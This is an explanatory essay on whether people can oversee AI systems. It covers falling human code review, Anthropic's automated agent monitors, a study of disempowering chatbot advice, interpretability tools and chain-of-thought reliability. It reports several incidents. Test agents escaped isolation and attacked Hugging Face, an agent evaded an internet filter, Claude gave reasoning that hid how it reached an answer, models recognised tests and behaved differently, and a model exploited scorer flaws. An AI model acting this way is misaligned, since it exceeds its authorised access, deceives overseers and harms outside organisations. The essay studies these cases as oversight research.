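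Suppose that developers used to spend *H* hours a month reviewing *N* requests. If the total hours stay the same and the number of requests rises to 2.09*N*, the time for each request becomes

*H* / (2.09*N*) ≈ 0.48 × *H*/*N*

or about 48% of what it was. The lines of code changed per developer rose even more, from 5,246 to 12,505 a month, so the time for each line would fall to about 42%.

He and colleagues measured the time from a request's first human review until it was merged or closed, not the hours people spent reviewing it. This time was about 20% longer for requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored than for comparable requests by the same developer. But a request can wait in a queue for a day and then be reviewed for two minutes, so the longer time doesn't show that anyone read more carefully.

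The records of who reviewed what are more informative:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of requests grew 3.1 times over the same period, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Multiplying the shares by the volume suggests that the number of requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. People were checking more work than before, but a smaller share of the total.

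A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and some changes hardly need human review. The company also chose to send many requests through AI review and automatic approval, and it could reverse that decision. So the shift is evidence that people gave up some checking, but not that they lost the ability to check.

### Sound work or missed faults

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, called reverts, fell slightly. It should have risen if the reviews that disappeared had been catching serious faults. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down only from 91% to 85%.

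One explanation is that the AI-written code is sound and much of the old reviewing achieved little. Another is that more faults are getting through but nobody has found them yet. The revert rate can't separate the two, because it is roughly a product:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change

A revert rate of 2% could mean that 4% of changes have a serious fault and people find and revert half of those, or that 8% have one and people find and revert a quarter. The share of faults that people find and revert could well fall when fewer people have read the code.

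He and colleagues also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-labelled requests. In the week after such a request merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also more likely, by almost the same margin, to add a new feature there. These contributors therefore seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs, which slightly favours the view that the work is sound. But the researchers couldn't match a fix to the change that had made it necessary, and they say their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but leave open whether it fell gradually.

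Several tests would tell sound work from missed faults:

- Experienced programmers could re-read a random sample of merged changes, with plenty of time and without knowing which ones AI had written.
- The company could plant known faults and count how many reviewers and later users find. If they found and reverted a quarter, a revert rate of 2% would imply that about 8% of changes have a serious fault, assuming that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.
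- Engineers could trace outages and security flaws back to the changes that caused them, over a year or more, and note who had reviewed each change.
- Managers could assign similar changes at random to human or automated review and compare the results.

Bodkin and colleagues describe two related proposals by Chan and colleagues for AI laboratories. In one, staff direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the usual oversight catches it. In the other, they examine past defects and how much review each had received. The sabotage test is probably the most useful, since it measures the checking directly, without waiting for an accident.

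### Review inside AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public AI projects on GitHub, covering 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any AI-written pull requests, with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the end.

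People still reviewed about 80% of the requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears if every contributor counts equally. For accounts that submit hundreds of automated requests, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Comments per line fell more than review rates did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. The amount of code grew by 183%, to 2.83 times as much, so the same number of comments spread over it would have lowered the rate to about 35% of its early 2024 level. The two calculations use slightly different sets of code, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that reviewers put in about as much effort as before and had more code to review.

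The drop may also have innocent explanations. AI tools can be wordy, automated reviewers may deal with trivial points first, and developers may correct an agent in a chat window without leaving a public comment. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems about right.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models had driven, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two people's impressions, and other staff may feel differently. But they fit Weizenbaum's account of programmers who no longer understand their own system, even though these programmers, unlike his, haven't left.

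The Next Web reports that human review has already become the constraint on Anthropic's output, and that the company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. According to this rule, if a task takes up a share *p* of a process and someone makes the task *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing takes 60% of the time and review takes 40%, instant writing makes the whole process only 2.5 times faster. After that, a company can speed up only by shortening the review. So a company racing its competitors has a growing incentive to cut human checking, even if nobody there thinks the checking is useless.

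Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it merges. In the company's test on past failures of its website, such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so defenders of machine review can fairly say that it catches some bugs people miss. But the other two thirds would have gotten past both the engineers and Claude.

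The writer and the reviewer may also share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they always miss the same faults.

Anthropic's AI agents also work under automated monitors. One monitor reads an agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Another reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people look at roughly 50. An automated ranking determines which one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts a person sees. This might be adequate, since people don't need to read every transcript if the automated monitoring is reliable. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the first monitor let through, so someone also has to test it with planted cases.

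Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people too. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts would choose a piece of research or code and ask the staff responsible to explain it at short notice, without using AI to answer. A failure would stop any release that depends on the work until the staff understood it. If staff couldn't explain a share *f* of the work, *n* random audits would find at least one piece they couldn't explain with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if the share is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%.

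The staff would have to understand the design, the code and the results, but not the internal computation of the trained model, which interpretability researchers are still trying to explain. This standard is sensible because it requires only the kind of understanding that engineers have always been able to reach. No laboratory has tried such an audit yet, and a company under pressure could easily weaken the standard.

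### People who ask Claude what to do

Most people who use chatbots have no colleague to review the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong for these users, based on conversations from Anthropic's website. Several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

Some researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Taking advice or losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, press them to adopt someone else's priorities, or draft a public comment that does not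 express their view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to such an outcome. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a rating of "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe".

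| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | For each, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had in fact adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had in fact acted against the user's own values | 0.018% |

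Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted this, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted.

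These low rates are evidence against the idea that chatbot users in general have stopped thinking for themselves. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers think they undercounted the actual harm, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. The study also leaves out more ordinary automation bias. If someone accepted a wrong answer about a tax rule without checking it, the conversation would probably get a mild rating or none.

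The researchers also examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given feedback on. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. Different kinds of people may have begun to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and so brought it more personal problems. Separating these causes would require testing the old and new models on the same conversations, or following the same users over time.

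Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers use people's preferences to train models, so a developer that trained on such ratings alone could end up with a more flattering chatbot without anyone intending it, much as Facebook's formula rewarded divisive posts. The researchers also tested a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to steer training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

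### Agents that broke into outside systems

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its output. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

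The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and then moved to contain them.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, first in April. The public learned of that first breach about three months after it happened, though Anthropic's staff may have known sooner. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

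Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned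 October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

inSüdthüringen's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that critics see the incidents as proof that even companies that stress safety can hardly keep full control of highly autonomous agents. The Hugging Face case is their best evidence. METR was evidently able to read and study the agents' messages afterwards, so opacity was not the main obstacle. Nobody at OpenAI had read them in time, which is the kind of delay Wiener warned about.

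Defenders can reply that the companies did stop the agents, pause valuable training and hold back a product, even though they couldn't explain the models' internal computation. Anthropic could also fix the immediate cause in its case, since people had configured a test badly and could configure the next one properly.

Both sides are right about different parts of control. The companies did not foresee what happened and were slow to notice it, but they could still withdraw the models. It is less clear whether they can correct the models' behaviour. OpenAI had paused training in August to strengthen its safeguards, but an agent still got past a filter in September. OpenAI appears to have responded much faster the second time, which suggests that its monitoring had improved more than its agents' behaviour.

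The incidents give only limited support to premise 4, that control is passing to the systems. For a few days in July the agents used access that nobody had given them, but there is no sign that they could have stopped OpenAI from shutting them down. OpenAI and its critics tend to understate how little control Hugging Face had. It had not set the agents' goal, could not correct them, and had to rely on another company to shut them down.

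## How much can researchers see inside a large language model?

Premise 2 is the claim that nobody can inspect how AI systems reach their outputs. Large language models are its hardest test because they are so large and work on almost any subject. In the 2025 blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." But researchers can now explain some of those things, and they have ways to check whether an explanation is right.

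### Why single neurons explain so little

Most of the units in a large language model, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a model by checking which texts give each neuron a high value. Researchers could label a neuron "Texas" if it responded only to mentions of Texas, but few neurons are that specific. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mixed responses partly to superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own.

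An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each concept has its own combination of values across the two neurons, which is a direction in the plane, and neither neuron has a meaning of its own. A concept's score is the sum of the two current values, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept's row. A text about Texas scores 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. A rhyme about Texas gives the neurons the values 0.5 and 0.87, which score 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for rhyme and −1 for code. If all three concepts are present, the values cancel to zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of text. A real model has thousands of neurons in each layer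 and room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which they call features, rather than neurons. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concept is still fuzzy.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for features automatically. It takes the list *x* of a model's intermediate values at some point and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

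*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

The *d*'s are the directions and the *f*'s measure how strongly each one is present. Training lowers the sum of the error in rebuilding *x* and a penalty proportional to *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ. The penalty pushes most of the *f*'s to zero. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call the result a sparse, linear reconstruction. A person or another language model then reads the texts for which a given *f* is high and guesses what the feature means.

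In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer transformer (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). Others soon scaled the method up to the largest models. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, however, so a set of features with plausible labels may still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may be easier or harder to analyze than this data, but the result is a good reason not to trust a feature just because its label sounds sensible.

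Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in 2025 whether the features were at least useful. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, and compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe is one direction *w* and one number *b*, which people fit to labelled examples so that

*w* · *x* + *b*

is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. A probe can easily latch on to accidents of its examples. The team hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would avoid this and cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

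The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying) that were absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a nasty text in capital letters. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when the team fitted them to the autoencoder's rebuilt values instead of the originals, so the autoencoder was apparently losing useful information.

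The autoencoders did help the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods on this kind of task too (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool.

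This is encouraging for monitoring but rather discouraging for explaining what models do. A probe that takes little compute can show that a model's internal values carry information about harmful intent, but not what the model does with that information. It also finds only what someone thought to look for and could supply examples of. Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, so they could in principle reveal something nobody expected, which is why researchers haven't given up on them.

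### From prompt to answer

Researchers can list a model's features without knowing how those features produce an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for tracking how one feature influences the next, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The method works in five steps:

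1. Train a replacement for the layers of neurons. It has 30 million features and a training objective that rewards it for giving nearly the same outputs as the neurons.
2. Run a prompt through the original and the replacement, and record the differences between them as "error nodes", so that the totals match again.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the final answer. This gives a graph, with features as points and influences as arrows.
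4. Remove the points and arrows that contribute little, label the remaining features by hand, and group those with related meanings.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is crucial because the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that sentence, or it might work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude was therefore using the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also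 contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

With this method, the researchers also found evidence that Claude sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes one word at a time. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the 30 million features may not include the words it plans.

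### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example is a sum. In the graph for 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running side by side.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model has, in effect, memorised the addition table for single digits.

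One path gives an estimate of 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5, and both are needed to determine the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the truth. The nearest candidates are 85, which is 7 away from 92, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the result. Its explanation described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same features active as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation doesn't match the computation because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. Since the school method also gives 95, someone who read only the answer and the explanation would have no reason to suspect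 that the model had used a different method.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text with no explicit arithmetic. In one academic citation, Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to add, and that the feature is not an artefact of one prompt. Researchers still don't know how Claude recognises that a citation requires addition.

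A complete explanation of addition exists for a much smaller system. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer only to add six-digit numbers, then worked out the algorithm it used. They copied this model into a new one, which they trained mostly on subtraction, and the new model reused the addition circuits for both tasks. The researchers could write and check a full account of the addition model because it had a single task, with one right answer to each problem. Nobody knows what an equivalent account would be for a model that also gives medical advice.

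### What circuit tracing misses

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graph's error nodes hold whatever the 30 million features failed to reproduce, and no one can interpret them. The original method also copied the attention patterns from the real model and treated them as fixed, so it could show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap with a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them. The graph can also show a chain of influences that exists in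 the replacement model but not in the real one, which is why the researchers place the most trust in changes in the real model's answers.

The most consistent finding was how complicated the model's mechanisms are. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully, even for simple prompts. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues reported a slightly more encouraging result in May 2026, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They looked for the part of a model's computation that best approximates its full output, and found that in a variety of models a small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next words. However, a small part of a network with billions of weights can still be far too big for a person to read, and people who worry about rare failures also care about the unlikely outputs.

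### Words a model is ready to say

The most important recent result comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They examined which words a model's intermediate values make it more likely to say, now or later. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain shares a small part of its information widely and keeps the rest local.

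Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. Suppose that someone nudges the values *h* at one layer of the model. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final values, from which the model computes a score for every word. For small nudges the change is proportional, so a table of numbers can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand texts, to separate what the values generally dispose the model to say from what they happen to do in one sentence. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is then

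word scores = *W* · *J* · *h*

where *J* is the average table for that layer and *W* is the model's own conversion from final values to word scores. The output is a ranked list of words. It costs one matrix multiplication per layer to compute *J* · *h*, far less than a circuit graph.

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6.

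In their main test, the researchers did this for 50 questions with one unspoken step, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random disturbance would almost never produce the right number of legs for an ant, so this is strong evidence that the lens often finds a step the model uses. But the swaps failed in 30% to 46% of trials, so the lens often misses the form in which the model holds the step.

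These word-like representations, which the paper calls the J-space, never account for more than 10% of the variation in a model's internal values, but they affect its answers more than that figure suggests. Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to find the model's full representation of an unspoken step, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space from changing in response.

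Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a well-known author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. Under the strongest suppression of the J-space, performance on questions that need an unspoken step fell to near zero, while simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, hardly suffered. Anthropic summarised such findings by saying that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which somewhat overstates what the experiments measured.

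For safety work, the lens is most interesting when it shows things a model doesn't write down. In some tests it contained words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed. Horvitz and West had warned about this possibility, and the lens gives engineers a way to look for it. In a model deliberately trained to write harmful code, the lens contained "secretly" and "trick".

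However, Gurnee and colleagues caution that the lens can show only single words or word fragments. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text, appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some readings make no sense. They add that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as fluent Spanish does. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

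Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. The company did invite comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. There, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the discovery an important step for interpretability, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, also reproduces a small example on an open model. That is a decent start for a paper published in July, though most of the numbers still come from Anthropic's own work.

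### Is written reasoning reliable?

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and companies monitor it for signs of trouble. Its value as evidence depends on whether the model's answer really comes from the written steps.

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows at least part of how it reaches its answer. Each word the model writes becomes an input for the next one, so it can use its own text as scratch paper. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space while Claude solved school mathematics problems. Claude's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. They infer that the written steps replaced work the model would otherwise have had to do internally. When a problem is too long to solve without scratch paper, someone reading the chain of thought therefore sees some of the actual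 computation.

In other cases the written steps don't show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case where the prompt gave Claude an answer to aim for. Its chain of thought looked like an ordinary calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value that would lead there. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is a milder case, though not strictly a chain of thought, since Claude wrote it after the answer.

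To test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers can simply change the step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't affect it. But this takes too long to do for every transcript a company collects.

A chain of thought that contains a plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but one that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that there is none. Monitoring is not necessarily getting easier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

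### What researchers expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece 2025). That is slightly overstated, since Weizenbaum said something similar about ordinary software in 1972, but no one had ever sold so many people a product whose individual parts were this hard to interpret. Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He worried that capabilities were advancing faster than interpretability and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, as Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* reports.

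The researchers who build the tools are more cautious. Lindsey and colleagues think their method might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but they see a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters. They say that a clean result should therefore make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe. Suppose that the chance of a hidden problem is *p*, and that a method finds such a problem with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a problem is

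*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden problem and the method finds one such problem in four, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 16%. A method that found 99 in 100 would lower it to about 0.25%. Nobody knows what share of problems today's tools find. Lindsey and colleagues gained insight into a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that figure doesn't estimate the share, because researchers can partly explain how a model handles a prompt and still miss a problem.

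Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that a full explanation is the right aim. They are not sure that a model contains a set of "true concepts" to be found. They argue that a decent approximation may be good enough to debug strange failures or detect deception, and that researchers should judge a tool by whether it beats simple alternatives at a useful task. They think sparse autoencoders are unlikely to be a game changer soon and may never be one.

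Their own experiment supports them, because the crude probe performed better, but they had thousands of labelled examples for that task. No one has thousands of examples of a commercial model secretly working against its developers, and probes trained on artificial cases may not recognise a real one. A method that finds things nobody has labelled would be most useful here, so the pragmatic argument is weakest for the danger that people like Amodei worry about most.

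The positions are also closer than their language suggests. A real MRI scan finds many tumours without explaining how the body works, and a tool meant to find "most problems" would also be partial. It is harder to see how anyone would know that Anthropic had reached that goal, because nobody can count the problems that researchers haven't found. The fairest test is probably to plant problems in a model and see whether researchers find them. Anthropic has models for this purpose. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that other colleagues had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. Features for those flaws were active in every conversation with a user, and suppressing them cut the chance that the model would add an unwanted extra rhyme to a poem from about 48% to 12%. In that case, though, the researchers knew what they were looking for.

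Anthropic might plausibly claim success on that kind of test by the end of 2027. A method reliable enough to certify that a model has no serious hidden problem looks much further off, and no work published in 2026 comes close to one.

### Which questions have answers

| Question about a model | Can researchers answer it now? |
| --- | --- |
| Do its internal values carry information about a given subject, such as harmful intent? | Usually, if they have labelled examples |
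| Did a particular concept affect this answer? | Often, by suppressing or swapping it |
| Through what steps did it reach this answer? | In part, for a minority of prompts |
| Does its written reasoning match its computation? | Sometimes, one case at a time |
| What is the complete explanation of this answer? | Only for tiny models with a single task |
| Does it have a hidden goal? | They may find one, but they can't rule one out |
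| How will it behave on a kind of input that nobody has tried? | Not reliably from its internals |

Researchers can inspect some of a large language model's internal computation, and they can show this by changing a step and predicting the new answer. But nobody can fully explain how such a model reaches even a simple answer. Premise 2 is therefore false as critics usually put it, though a weaker version, that researchers cannot inspect these models completely, is true.

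Researchers have good answers mostly to questions about one concept or one prompt, but predicting what a model will do requires answers that hold for prompts no one has written yet. Every method here except reading the written reasoning also requires access to the model's internal numerical values, so someone who uses Claude through a website can't use those methods.

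## Can people control a system whose inner workings they do not understand?

Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers, so much of the argument depends on premise 3, the claim that people cannot control what they cannot inspect. If "inspect" means following the internal computation, medicine is a counterexample.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared opaque AI systems to drugs whose mechanisms are not understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had evidence of how the drug affected patients.

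London adds that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and the organisers stopped it early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there is usually a theory of why each should work. So London wants regulators to approve an AI system for a specific task once trials show that it works, much as they approve a drug for a specific disease. He thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

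This is a good answer to premise 3 as critics usually put it, but the comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a software company can replace its model overnight, while aspirin remains the same molecule.

The other difficulty is knowing what to test. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. This matched the records, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, so Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

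London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is true, but the team noticed the asthma problem because it appeared as a rule in a readable model trained on the same data. The network would have scored very well on a test against past records, so people learned which test they needed by inspecting the readable model instead.

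### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for London's position comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested AI in breast screening much as researchers test drugs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half of its 105,934 women to this double reading and half to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

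The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. They indicate how much screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts behind them.

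| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of the cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

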